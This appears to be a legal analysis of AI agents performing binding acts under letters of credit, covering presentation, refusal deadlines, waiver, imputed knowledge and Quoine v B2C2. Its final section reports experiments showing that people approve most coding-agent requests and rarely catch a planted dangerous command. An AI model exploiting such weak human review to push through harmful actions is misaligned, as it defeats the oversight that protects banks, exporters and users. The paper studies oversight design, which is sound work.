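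Neither UCP 600 nor the eUCP requires a human for any act. Both assign acts to roles that companies fill, such as the issuing bank, the applicant (the buyer) and the beneficiary (the exporter). UCP 600 accepts signatures by any "mechanical or electronic method of authentication". The eUCP defines an electronic signature as one that "a person" executes or adopts, but nothing in it suggests that a company cannot be that person. Its definition of a data processing system includes automated means that "initiate an action", which resembles the American definition of an electronic agent. But the eUCP mostly uses the term for the system that receives documents, so the drafters were probably not thinking about software that decides to pay.

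| Act | Whose rights change | Can anyone undo it? | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing the credit | The exporter gains a right to payment against matching documents | Only with the exporter's agreement | Bank |
| Amending it | The amendment binds the bank at once, and the exporter once it accepts | The exporter can reject it; after acceptance, any change needs both | Bank, then exporter |
| Presenting documents | The bank must examine them and decide in time | The exporter can correct them and present again before the last day | Exporter, or someone acting for it |
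| Determining that they comply | The bank must pay | The rules provide no way back | Bank |
| Refusing them | The bank need not pay, if it had a valid reason | The bank can still accept a waiver, but cannot add reasons | Bank |
| Waiving a discrepancy | The buyer gives up its objection, and the bank may pay | The rules provide no way back | Buyer, then bank |
| Paying | The exporter's claim ends, and the bank can claim from the buyer | Not under the credit; the bank would need a separate claim | Bank |

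### Why a credit is hard to take back

Article 7 of UCP 600 binds the bank irrevocably from the moment it issues the credit. Under article 10, nobody can then change or cancel the credit without the exporter's agreement. Both rules apply even if the credit is not labelled irrevocable.

The credit is also independent of the sale, because the exporter could place little reliance on a promise that the buyer could cancel. Under article 4, the bank is not concerned with the contract of sale, even if the credit mentions it, and cannot use the buyer's complaints against the exporter as a defence. If the exporter and the buyer call off the sale, the credit stays open until the exporter also agrees to cancel the credit.

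Because a letter of credit is independent of the contract of sale, the bank cannot rely on that contract to correct a drafting mistake in the credit. Suppose the buyer asks for a credit payable against an invoice and a clean bill of lading, but the bank's AI agent leaves out the bill when it writes and sends the credit. The exporter can now collect $160,000 with only an invoice, which it writes itself and does not have to sign. The bank can propose an amendment that restores the bill, but the exporter may decline. The buyer can object to reimbursing the bank for a credit it never requested.

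National law on mistake might release the bank, as it might release the exporter that offered coffee at $4 a bag. But a missing document is much less obvious than a price 99% too low, and some credits do call for very few documents. A person who reads the draft before it goes out can put the bill back in a few seconds, whereas correcting it afterwards requires the exporter's agreement.

A bank can commit itself even before it issues a credit. Under article 11, a bank that sends a preliminary advice of a credit must issue that credit on consistent terms. If an exporter asks for news and the bank's AI agent emails back that a credit for $160,000 will follow tomorrow, the exporter could argue that the bank is already committed. The bank would probably be right to answer that an informal email is not a preliminary advice, but it would prefer to avoid the dispute.

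### Amendments and the exporter's silence

When the bank issues an amendment, for example to move the last shipping date, it is bound at once. The exporter keeps its rights under the old terms until it accepts the amendment, and it does not have to reply. A clause saying that the amendment takes effect unless the exporter objects by a certain date has no effect under Article 10.

The exporter can still accept an amendment by accident. If it has said nothing and then presents documents that satisfy both the credit and the pending amendment, the presentation counts as acceptance under article 10. Suppose the amendment adds an inspection certificate to the required documents. If an AI agent attaches one as a precaution, the exporter has accepted the amendment. If the bank then refuses the documents for some other reason and the exporter has to present a new set, that set must also include a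 certificate.

Accepting only part of an amendment is also risky, because the rules treat this as a rejection of the whole amendment. If an amendment sets a later shipping date and a lower amount, and the exporter's agent accepts only the date, the exporter might ship after the original deadline, believing it has more time.

### Presentation, and what the exporter promises by it

Under the eUCP, the exporter may send its documents separately, so it must send a notice of completeness. Without that notice, no presentation has taken place, even if every document has reached the bank's server. An automatic receipt from the bank does not replace the notice, because under the eUCP it does not imply that anyone has viewed, examined, accepted or refused the documents.

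The carrier shipped the coffee on 22 May 2026. UCP 600 allows 21 calendar days after shipment to present an original bill of lading, so the last day is Friday 12 June, unless the credit expires sooner. If the exporter's AI agent uploads all the documents on 1 June but does not send the notice until 13 June, the exporter loses its right to payment from the bank and has to pursue the buyer. If the agent sends the notice before it uploads the bill, the bank may examine an incomplete set and refuse it.

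UCP 600 defines presentation as a delivery of documents and attaches no promise to it. American law does. If New York law governs the credit, New York State Senate's *Section 5-110 Warranties* sets out two promises that the exporter makes once the bank honours the presentation:

- It promises the bank and the buyer that the presentation involves no forgery or fraud within the meaning of section 5-109.
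- It promises the buyer that the drawing does not violate their agreement, or any other agreement that the credit was meant to support.

The first promise is based on *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-109*, as published by Public.Law. The section covers required documents that are forged or materially fraudulent, and payments that would facilitate a material fraud by the exporter.

The statute imposes these promises on the company whose presentation succeeded, even if nobody there intends them or knows they exist, so an AI agent can trigger them by uploading three files. As worded, the first promise also covers facts the exporter doesn't know. If a third party forged a required weight certificate and the agent presented it without detecting the forgery, the exporter would still have broken the promise.

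The clean bill for the wet coffee is an easier case. The carrier issued it, so it is not a forgery, and the carrier's software mistakenly left out the remark about 12 wet bags. The exporter has therefore probably kept the first promise, although it might not have if it knew about the wet bags.

Whether the exporter breaks the second promise depends on the contract of sale. If the contract lets the exporter draw the price only for sound coffee, drawing $160,000 for 388 sound bags and 12 wet ones violates it. If the contract requires sound coffee but makes payment depend only on the documents, the exporter has broken the contract by shipping wet bags, but arguably not by drawing the money. In practice, the buyer would probably sue under the contract of sale in either case. The warranty matters more when an AI agent draws on a credit that the parties had agreed not to use, for example because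 the buyer had already paid by bank transfer.

The invoice needs more care than the bill because it is the exporter's own statement. If the agent describes the goods as "400 bags of sound, dry arabica", the exporter has made a false statement about 12 of them and cannot blame the carrier. This does not affect the bank's claim against the buyer, because article 34 relieves the bank of responsibility for the accuracy of the documents and the condition of the goods.

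### What the bank examines

The bank decides on the documents alone, and some of the rules it applies are arithmetic. Where a credit states a weight, the exporter may usually ship up to 5% more or less, so 22,800 kilograms would be acceptable under a credit for 24,000. This tolerance does not apply if the quantity is stated in packing units, as it is in the coffee credit. A bill for 399 bags is therefore discrepant, unless the credit is for "about 400", which allows 10% either way.

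Other rules need interpretation. Under article 14, data in different documents need not be identical but must not conflict, "when read in context" with the credit, the document itself and standard banking practice. Software that compares text letter by letter would flag "Harbor St." on the invoice against "Harbour Street" in the credit. But article 14 expressly allows the buyer's and the exporter's addresses to differ as long as the country is the same, so this is usually not a discrepancy. Language models should handle such differences better than older software, but even experts can disagree about how to read data in "context". Business Standard reports that an ICC paper on strict compliance found "no merit in attempting a definition" of the subject.

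Two further rules apply to electronic documents. If the bill of lading is on an outside platform that is unavailable when the bank tries to examine it, that is normally a discrepancy. But the bank may not refuse the documents because it cannot open a file in the format the credit required. If its AI agent cannot read such a file, the bank must still find a way to examine it before the deadline.

### Five banking days

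Suppose the exporter presents the documents, with the notice of completeness, on Monday 1 June 2026. If there are no holidays, the five banking days after that are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 June, so the bank must give any notice of refusal by the close of 8 June. If the notice of completeness arrives only on Wednesday 3 June, the deadline moves to Wednesday 10 June.

A bank does not shorten this period by running its software at the weekend. UCP 600 counts days on which a bank is "regularly open" at the relevant place. Because the eUCP treats an electronic address as the place for presentation, an exporter might argue that a bank whose system runs continuously is open every day. But the eUCP also provides for a bank that is open while its system is down, which suggests that whether a bank is open does not depend on whether its system is running.

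To refuse, the bank must send the exporter a single notice in which it states that it is refusing, lists each discrepancy it relies on, and says what it is doing with the documents. It may, for example, hold them until the exporter gives instructions. Under article 16, a bank that does not follow these steps can no longer claim that the documents fail to comply.

Now change the facts so that the credit requires shipment to Hamburg and the bill says Antwerp. This is a genuine discrepancy, and the bank's AI agent handles the refusal:

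| What the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|
| On 3 June, a notice that names the wrong port and says the bank is holding the documents for instructions | The refusal is valid, and the exporter has until 12 June to present a corrected bill |
| On 3 June, a notice that "the documents contain discrepancies and we cannot pay" | The refusal fails, because it identifies no discrepancy and does not say what is happening to the documents |
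| On 3 June, a complete notice that objects only to "Harbor St."; on 5 June, a second notice that names the wrong port | The first notice gives no valid reason and the second comes too late to add one, so the bank must pay |
| On 9 June, a complete and accurate notice | The notice is one day late, and the bank must pay |
| Nothing | The bank must pay |

In the last four cases, the exporter receives $160,000 despite presenting a bill of lading that names the wrong port. The bank must then ask the buyer for reimbursement, and the buyer can object that it specified Hamburg. Article 16 prevents the bank from raising that objection against the exporter but does not mention the buyer, so the bank may have to bear the loss.

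A detailed notice on 4 June would probably not repair the vague one of 3 June, because the bank may give only one notice. Human staff can make the same mistake. ICC's *Docdex Table of Contents* (2017), a list of expert decisions on trade finance disputes, includes a case about whether a bank had lost its right to refuse because it had neither quoted a valid discrepancy nor given the required single notice.

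Software could make the fault more common, though, because programs routinely resend a message when no confirmation arrives. An exact copy should do no harm, but an AI agent that writes each message from scratch may word the second notice differently or add something new, and the exporter can then dispute which notice counts.

The single notice also gives the agent a reason to list every oddity it can find. This is fairly safe legally for the bank, because one valid discrepancy is enough to justify refusal and the ICC's technical advisers assess each one separately. In ICC's *Consolidated draft opinion august 2025* (2025), for example, they found one ground valid and rejected another because the credit had given no clear instruction on the point. But the exporter has to deal with the whole list. If it receives thirty objections at the close of 8 June, it has four days to work out which ones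 matter and get a new bill from the carrier, instead of the ten it would have had after a refusal on 2 June.

### Waiver and payment

The bank may ask the buyer to waive a discrepancy. Article 16 leaves this to the bank's "sole judgement", which means that nobody can compel the bank to ask, not that a human must decide. The request does not extend the five days, so a bank still waiting for the buyer's answer on 8 June has to refuse anyway. Even if the buyer agrees, the bank can decline the waiver and refuse to pay, for instance because it now doubts that the buyer can reimburse it.

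Two AI agents could complete a waiver in seconds, which may be too fast for the exporter. After a refusal, the exporter might prefer to take its documents back and sell the coffee to someone else at a higher price. UCP 600 lets the bank hold the documents until it accepts a waiver or receives other instructions. An ICC query quotes credits that allow the bank to release refused documents to the buyer on a waiver without telling the exporter or other presenter. If agents on both sides handled the waiver under such a clause, the exporter could lose its chance to give instructions before anyone at the company had read the refusal.

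A waiver covers only the presentation for which it is given. According to ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025), an unadopted draft of banking practice guidance, a bank that has accepted a discrepancy before can refuse a similar one later. An AI agent that learns from a bank's past decisions might treat an earlier waiver as a rule. The bank can choose to be that consistent, but the agent should not tell the exporter that the bank must accept a similar discrepancy next time.

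Payment is about as final as issuing the credit. In a query in ICC's *DCI Vol17n1 QueriesAndResponses*, a bank asked whether it could reclaim an overpayment, given that payment under UCP is normally without recourse, meaning the bank cannot demand it back from the recipient. If the bank's agent pays $166,000 instead of $160,000, the bank may have a claim for the extra $6,000 under the general law on mistaken payments. If the agent pays the correct amount against documents it should have refused, the bank's position is much weaker, because the exporter received exactly the amount due under the credit.

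The bank can therefore correct a wrongful refusal more easily than a wrongful payment. It can pay the next day, perhaps with interest, though the delay may have harmed an exporter that was counting on the money.

### When checking becomes deciding

Under article 15, the bank must pay when it "determines" that a presentation complies. If the bank's software reports no discrepancies in the morning and an employee notices that afternoon that the documents name the wrong port, the exporter could argue that the bank had already determined compliance and could not take it back.

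The bank should win if it treats the software's report as advice to the employee. UCP 600 does not specify who determines compliance within a bank, so the bank can organise this as it likes, and it is still examining the documents until the person or system with that power decides. But if a clean report releases the payment automatically, the software has made the determination, and an employee who looks at the file later is auditing a decision that already binds the bank. The bank will also find it hard to call the report internal advice if the agent has already told the exporter that the documents comply.

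A bank that wants a human to decide also has to plan for that human's absence. Suppose its policy requires an officer to approve every refusal, the agent prepares a flawless notice on 3 June, and the officer is ill until 9 June. The deadline for refusal passes, and the bank loses its right to refuse even though no human decided to pay. If a statute made unapproved refusals void, the bank would lose that right even if the agent had sent the notice on time. If an officer must approve payments instead, the officer's absence holds up the payment, but the bank still owes the money.

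### How banks use AI on documentary credits

Banks say publicly that AI reads the documents and people make the important decisions. Most of the systems they describe stop before a binding step, but the descriptions are often vague about where the software stops.

Microsoft's *Reimagining trade finance with AI* describes a prototype for exporters that the company built with the banks ANZ, HSBC and Lloyds and showed at Sibos 2025, a banking conference in Frankfurt. In the demonstration, a simulated seller received a letter of credit in the standard interbank message format. An AI agent extracted the terms, compared them with the invoice and shipping data in the seller's business software, found mismatches in items such as currency and amount, and suggested a correction. The system sent the data to the bank "once verified", but Microsoft does not say who verified it.

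The last step in that demonstration may not have been a presentation, because under the eUCP the seller would still have to send a notice of completeness. In the coffee sale, the seller would also have to transfer the bill of lading. A company could let the agent do everything before the notice of completeness and have an employee send the notice.

South Korea's Hana Bank introduced a comparable tool in 2025. According to an article published by ICC (2025), exporters upload their documents through the bank's website and AI reviews them, so that the exporters can fix discrepancies quickly. The review is part of a service in which the bank advances money against export documents, so its result bears directly on a decision to pay. The article describes the review as automated, but does not say that the decision to advance the money is.

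HSBC's chief operating officer for global trade solutions called human judgement essential for "understanding exceptions and making the decisions that matter". This does not make clear whether a person also approves the payment when the software finds no exception. Atkins reports that HSBC declined to answer questions about its checking system. Many of its competitors buy their software from specialist vendors. JP Morgan and Lloyds use Cleareye, Deutsche Bank and SMBC use Traydstream, and BNP Paribas and ING use Conpend.

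Standard Chartered's *Augmented intelligence* more explicitly calls a "human-in-the-loop" necessary for now in every use of AI it discusses, including comparing documents with a letter of credit, because AI models sometimes make things up. Samuel Mathew, the bank's head of documentary trade, expects AI to assist staff for three to five years before "selective, low-risk automation" begins. He justifies human involvement by the software's unreliability, not by a legal requirement, so the case for it would weaken as the models improve.

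On the traders' side, Centalion's treasury employees approve every instrument that its AI agent prepares, and PYMNTS reports that the company plans to extend the agent to its other credit facilities. The employee's approval sends a request to a bank, which decides whether to issue or amend the instrument. A binding undertaking therefore requires at least one more decision after the employee's approval, although nothing guarantees that a human at the bank makes it.

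### The ICC's position

The ICC considered automated checking before the current AI agents existed. Its *Automation of Document Examination under Documentary Credits* offered guidance to bank executives interested in automating the work. For *Financing for international trade is looking for benefits offered by artificial intelligence*, OP Media interviewed two members of the working group behind an ICC white paper on the subject. One of them, Antti Niemelä of OP Corporate Bank, described levels of automation, the last of which was fully automatic.

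The ICC's newer *Uniform Rules for Digital Trade Transactions (URDTT) Version 1.0* (2021), which cover wholly electronic trade, also allow for automation. Their introduction says that companies can set up systems that run from end to end "without requiring human interaction". It contrasts the rules with the eUCP, which it says is not fully digital because banks still reconcile data by hand. This passage describes what the technology can do, but does not establish when software's conclusion counts as a bank's determination under UCP 600.

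The ICC does not appear to have issued an opinion on that question or any recent guidance on examination by AI. ICC's *Trade Finance News* listed neither as of late October 2026. The ICC body responsible for these rules meets in November, and the programme in ICC UK's *ICC Global Banking Commission Meeting* mentions AI as one topic in a conversation about new financial technologies but has no session on AI examination.

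An article from July 2026 in the ICC Digital Library argues that AI can support document review but cannot replace professional judgement, for example in deciding how an earlier ICC opinion applies to new facts. It also warns that experienced examiners are retiring faster than banks replace them. The article gives its author's views, not the ICC's. Supporters of the AI vendors disagree. According to Global Trade Review's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision*, they say the vendors' systems can easily learn UCP 600 and make judgements that specialists have long made.

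A new edition of the rules will not settle the matter soon either. Global Trade Review reports that 21 of the ICC's national committees, including those of Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, rejected a revision of UCP 600, while China, France, Singapore and Bangladesh were among those in favour. The ICC has instead set up four working groups for 2026 and 2027, on interpretation, transport documents, standby credits and education. According to an ICC article from May, which again gives only its author's view, a later revision remains possible and technology is meant to fit the existing rules.

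Article 1 of UCP 600 lets a credit expressly modify or exclude any of the rules, so a bank and its customers could already agree in the credit that only a named officer may determine compliance, or that a refusal is valid only if such an officer has approved it. An exporter might welcome the second clause, because the bank could then also lose its right to refuse by failing to get that approval.

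## Acts whose effect depends on what someone knew

The effect of some constitutive acts depends on what a person knew when performing them. Attribution makes an AI agent's presentation of documents the exporter's act, but it does not establish what the exporter knew, and a court may still have to decide whether the exporter was honest. In 2020, Singapore's highest court dealt with this problem by considering what the programmer knew. That approach works for simple trading programs but not for an AI agent that chooses its own terms, and no alternative is generally accepted.

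In the wet coffee example, the carrier's AI agent issued a clean bill although the loading record listed 12 wet bags. Suppose the carrier also sent that record to the exporter, whose AI agent stored it with the other shipping files, presented the clean bill and collected $160,000. No employee opened the record. It is unclear whether the exporter knew the bill was false.

### Rules that depend on knowledge

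In American law, section 7-501 of the Uniform Commercial Code can protect even the buyer of a stolen bill of lading, but only if they bought it for value, in good faith, without notice of anyone else's claim, and in the regular course of business or financing. The rule spares banks and traders from investigating the history of every bill, which is help that a buyer who already knows of the claim doesn't need.

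Suppose a dishonest employee of the exporter's software vendor offers the exporter's bill to a trader. The exporter finds out and emails the trader a warning, but the trader's AI agent files the email and buys the bill ten minutes later. Under section 1-202 of the Code, information counts for an organisation once it reaches "the individual conducting that transaction", or once it would have reached that individual if the organisation had reasonable routines for passing on important information. No individual conducted this transaction, so a court would probably look at whether the trader's routines were reasonable. They are not reasonable if its software neither acts on warnings about stolen bills nor tells anyone about them.

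An exporter's right to payment under a letter of credit also depends on what it knew, because a bank need not pay an exporter that is using the documents to commit fraud. In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1982), a credit required shipment by 15 December 1976, but the goods were loaded a day late. An employee of the carrier's loading brokers put the 15th on the bill of lading, and the exporter presented it believing the date was right. The House of Lords held that the false date did not excuse the bank from paying. The bank could have refused only if the exporter had presented documents containing material statements that the exporter knew were untrue.

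American law depends less on what the exporter knew. Section 5-109 of the Code, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Fraud and forgery*, applies no matter who is responsible for the forgery or fraud, but protects certain people according to their own state of mind. For example, the issuing bank must still pay a nominated bank (one that the credit authorises to pay the exporter) that gave value in good faith and without notice of the forgery or fraud.

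The fraud also has to be material. The official comment on section 5-109 compares two sellers who knowingly invoice 1,000 barrels of salad oil, one after delivering 998 and the other after delivering five. Only the second is clearly committing material fraud. Twelve wet bags out of 400 are much closer to the first case, so an American court might find no material fraud even if the exporter knew everything. The wet bags are treated as material from here on, to keep the question of knowledge separate.

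The law of mistake, which might release the exporter that offered coffee at $4 a bag from the contract, also depends on what the other side knew. That knowledge is fairly simple to establish when the other side is human. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a US customer who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to accept one dollar for a new car. The customer knew that the dealer did not intend to sell at that price. When software acts on both sides, as in the coffee sale, perhaps nobody knew anything when the contract was formed.

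### The trades in Quoine v B2C2

The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers could trade. B2C2 was a smaller market maker on the exchange. Both traded through software without human involvement.

The trades resulted from a chain of events over six days:

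1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders. It raised no alarm, because its error alerts were off.
2. The existing orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin gradually ran out, and by 19 April very few remained.
3. From these few orders, the platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best available price.
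4. B2C2's software also lacked market prices to work from. It used a fallback price that its programmer had set in advance, 10 Bitcoin for one Ether.
5. The platform matched the customers' orders with B2C2's in 13 trades, at 10 Bitcoin or a tiny fraction less.

The market rate was around 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether, so the customers paid about 250 times that. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made filled orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the trades were invalid because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it, or should have known.

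### Why the court looked to the programmer

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if one party merely ought to have known of such a mistake and behaved unconscionably. Under either rule, the judges had to examine someone's state of mind, but nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

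The majority therefore looked at what was in the mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software. The software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

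The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen wanted the software to keep running when it had no prices to work from, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had twice lowered the fallback price, first to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price unlikely but did not rule it out.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge for using much the same test, arguing that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that someone else has yet to make. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. It also took into account anything that the programmer, or the person running the software, learned before the contract was formed. If Boonen had heard about Quoine's passwords on 18 April and left his software running to profit from the failure, B2C2 would probably have lost.

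The majority also had a ground for rejecting the common law defence that did not depend on knowledge. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work, but the majority held that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract. It went on to consider what Boonen knew partly because it left open whether such an assumption could matter under the more flexible rules of equity.

### The dissent

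Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, thought the majority had assessed knowledge at the wrong time. The majority's test required Boonen to have known in advance that nobody could ever accept the fallback price except by mistake, and left out what was happening in the market that night. Mance would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen the trades as the result of a fundamental error.

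At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2's Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to count and, if anything, helped B2C2, because someone who had planned to exploit a failure would hardly have reacted like that. Mance thought it showed that any trader would have concluded there had been a breakdown.

Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought that using them should not commit anyone to the results of an obvious malfunction. He would have treated the trades as voidable rather than void, so a court could have refused to undo them if, for example, B2C2's software had already sold the Bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

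The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade through software without reserving a right to review the trades, so the court should not give them one afterwards. This objection is strong on an exchange, where traders need to rely on completed trades, but weaker for a single sale of coffee that the exporter tries to correct an hour later. Mance's test also suits cases where the error is visible in the contract itself, such as a price 250 times the market rate.

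### Software that nobody programmed to do what it did

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had remarked that the law would develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own", but neither court had to say how because the case involved no AI agent.

B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, and it could not develop its own responses. These two properties need not go together in an AI agent. An operator can often configure a language model to repeat its answers quite reliably, but nobody chose those answers. The majority could look to what Boonen knew because he had picked the number 10. If the exporter's AI agent negotiates a price of $396, nobody at the exporter or the software company picked that figure, even if the agent would reach it again in the same circumstances.

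Courts elsewhere have used *Quoine* mainly in deciding questions about cryptocurrency. For example, the New Zealand High Court discussed it in *Ruscoe v Cryptopia* (2020) when deciding whether a failed exchange held its customers' coins on trust. No court appears to have applied the reasoning about knowledge in *Quoine* to an AI agent.

Academic writers have taken more interest in that reasoning. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state matters when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. Cheong and Zou, in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, conclude that the law of mistake could not resolve the dispute in *Quoine* and favour adapting statutes on unconscionable conduct.

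Others would avoid asking what the software believed. Gilbert + Tobin reports an argument by a writer named Oliver that anyone who sets up an AI agent to make contracts makes an open offer on whatever terms the agent proposes. Oliver warns that treating the program as a legal agent would force courts into difficult and expensive inquiries about its beliefs. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) similarly treats such software as its user's instrument. These views explain why the user is bound, but a court applying the rules on fraud or mistake must still decide what the user knew.

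*The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent has always been more than a report of what was in someone's mind, since courts routinely infer or impute it to allocate blame and manage risk. Courts could treat knowledge the same way, asking which source of knowledge makes a particular rule work sensibly, without having to determine what an AI agent "really" knew.

### UNCITRAL's decision to leave the question to judges

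While preparing its Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on a party's state of mind. One suggestion was that the design of the system, including its programming, and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation could show a person's state of mind. That is close to the approach in *Quoine*. The drafters dropped the idea because national requirements about intention and knowledge vary so much and arise in so many situations. They left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

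The optional article 8 on unexpected actions partly avoids the problem, because it uses an objective test of what the other party should have known. If article 8 had applied in *Quoine*, the customers might have won, since a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. But the parties' agreement overrides the article, and B2C2 would have cited the term that made filled orders irreversible.

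### Four ways to decide what the exporter knew

| Whose knowledge counts | Did the exporter know about the wet bags? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person who set up the agent | No, unless that person meant it to hide such facts | Says little about decisions the agent makes months later |
| The person who supervises it | No, unless someone or something alerted that person | The company decides what the supervisor sees |
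| Everything the agent processed | Yes, if processing includes storing a file | May treat forgotten data as dishonesty |
| A reasonable exporter | Yes, if a reasonable exporter would have checked the record | Treats carelessness like knowledge |

Suppose an employee set up the exporter's agent in January and told it to present documents as soon as they matched the credit. She could not have known about coffee loaded in May. A test based on her knowledge would still catch a company that deliberately instructs its software to ignore adverse loading records, but it would miss nearly every other case. Her state of mind in January also explains less of what the agent does as the agent decides more for itself.

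The agent's supervisor might be a manager who gets a daily list of presentations. The majority in *Quoine* supports considering what he knew, because its inquiry included the knowledge of the person running the software. But the list did not mention wet bags. A court can treat someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as knowing it, which the Singapore Court of Appeal calls "Nelsonian knowledge". This rule doesn't help much here, because a manager who has seen three hundred uneventful presentations has no reason to suspect the next one.

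Agency law provides a more demanding answer, called imputed knowledge. It treats a principal as knowing the facts its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector whose agent buys land for her. The agent discovers an unrecorded claim on the land but doesn't tell her. She takes the land subject to the claim, as if she had known about it.

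DeMott justifies the rule mainly by the agent's incentives. Agents may keep quiet about facts that their principals would prefer not to know, and without imputation the principals would profit from the silence. An AI agent may have no motive to keep quiet, but the company that configures it does. The exporter can decide whether the software reports wet bags to a manager or only stores the record.

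An AI agent is not a legal agent, so a court could apply imputation only by analogy. If it did, the exporter would probably be treated as having known about the 12 bags. According to Mik, DeMott warns in a 2026 article that a company could become responsible for knowing all material information that its AI agent processed, inferred or perhaps could reasonably have inferred. But DeMott also thinks that imputation could simplify litigation and make the opacity of AI matter less. Mik is more cautious, because the doctrine developed for knowledge in human brains, and "knowledge" in the weights of a neural network is difficult to extract.

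That difficulty matters more for information that may have been in the model's training data, such as a news report about damp warehouses at the port, than for the loading record, which is an ordinary file that reached the exporter on a known date. A court could impute knowledge of the files to the exporter without imputing knowledge of everything in the model.

A court could also distinguish between storing a file and using it. If the loading record sat unopened in a folder, the agent resembles a clerk with an unread letter in her tray. If the agent's log shows that it processed the entry "12 bags wet" and presented the clean bill anyway, the agent looks much more like a clerk who read the letter and kept quiet. The exporter would be responsible for that clerk's fraud, so it seems reasonable to treat the exporter as knowing in the second case, at least when deciding whether the bank may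 refuse payment, though punishing anyone for fraud should require more.

An objective test can take two forms. Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded from the actual circumstances. If those include the loading record, a reasonable trader would have concluded that the clean bill was false, but this assumes the knowledge in dispute. Under Article 8, the test is what a party could reasonably be expected to have known, so the question for the exporter is whether it should have checked the record. That depends partly on what other exporters do. It may also come to depend on how easily software can check the record, because an exporter whose agent can read it in a second has little excuse for not checking.

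None of the four answers suits every rule. An objective test fits the protection of buyers without notice, since section 1-202 already takes into account what reasonable routines would have revealed. It also fits obvious mistakes, where the party that benefits loses only a windfall. It does not fit the English fraud exception, because the seller in *United City Merchants* was entitled to payment as long as it was honest, even if more careful checking would have exposed the false date. For fraud, a better test seems to be what information the software used in making the presentation and what the people who configured or supervised it knew.

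### Whether a human approver would know more

Suppose a law required an employee to approve every presentation. If the approval screen shows the clean bill next to the loading record and she reads both, she knows about the wet bags and can stop the presentation. If she goes ahead anyway, the bank has a human whose honesty a court can examine and who can give evidence about what she saw.

But the screen may show only "All documents match" and a button. She approves in good faith without learning about the bags. The exporter could also assign the task to someone in another office who cannot see the loading records. If the law considered only what the approver knew, the exporter would be safer from an accusation of fraud than if its AI agent had read the record and presented the bill without human approval.

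English courts have faced a similar problem with human agents. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about a defect, and his estate agent, who did not, made false statements about the property to the buyers. The Court of Appeal found no fraud because neither had been dishonest, and it refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's words. An owner who deliberately kept an agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead buyers could still be liable. The buyers would have to prove this intent, which is just as hard to prove about the design of an approval screen.

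The American rule on notice makes it harder for a trader to protect itself simply by choosing someone who knows nothing to approve the purchase. The employee who approves the purchase of a bill of lading would probably be "the individual conducting that transaction", so human approval would fill the gap that the AI agent left. If the trader's software had received a warning that the bill was stolen but had not shown it to her, the court would ask whether reasonable routines would have brought it to her attention.

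## What evidence shows about human approval of AI actions

Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's act helps only if that person sometimes spots a problem and stops the act. No published study seems to have tested whether this happens with legally binding trade acts, such as issuing a bill of lading or accepting documents under a letter of credit. The nearest evidence is about programmers who approve coding agents' actions, and bank employees who signed documents and released payments before AI agents existed. It suggests that people approve routine requests almost automatically, and that extra approvers do little good if they all rely on the same information.

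### Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs software, and may ask its user for permission before each command. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

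Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of requests is not careless by itself. Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out whether people notice a harmful command. The 1,053 paid testers did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

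Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six that the filter allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943. On these figures, human approval adds about half a percentage point to the filter's block rate.

Anthropic published this to support a feature that replaces most requests with the filter. The comparison does not show how often the filter blocks harmless commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, while an employee who approves a $160,000 presentation has more at stake and probably sees far fewer requests a day. But the decline over a session may well also occur in a carrier's office, where someone releases hundreds of nearly identical bills of lading and almost all of them are correct.

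Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the coding agent proposes. Some of them have probably just changed their minds about what they want, so this figure doesn't show how often users catch errors. Still, a contract for 400 bags of coffee is more like a plan than a line of code, because the person approving it can read it and knows what the company wants.

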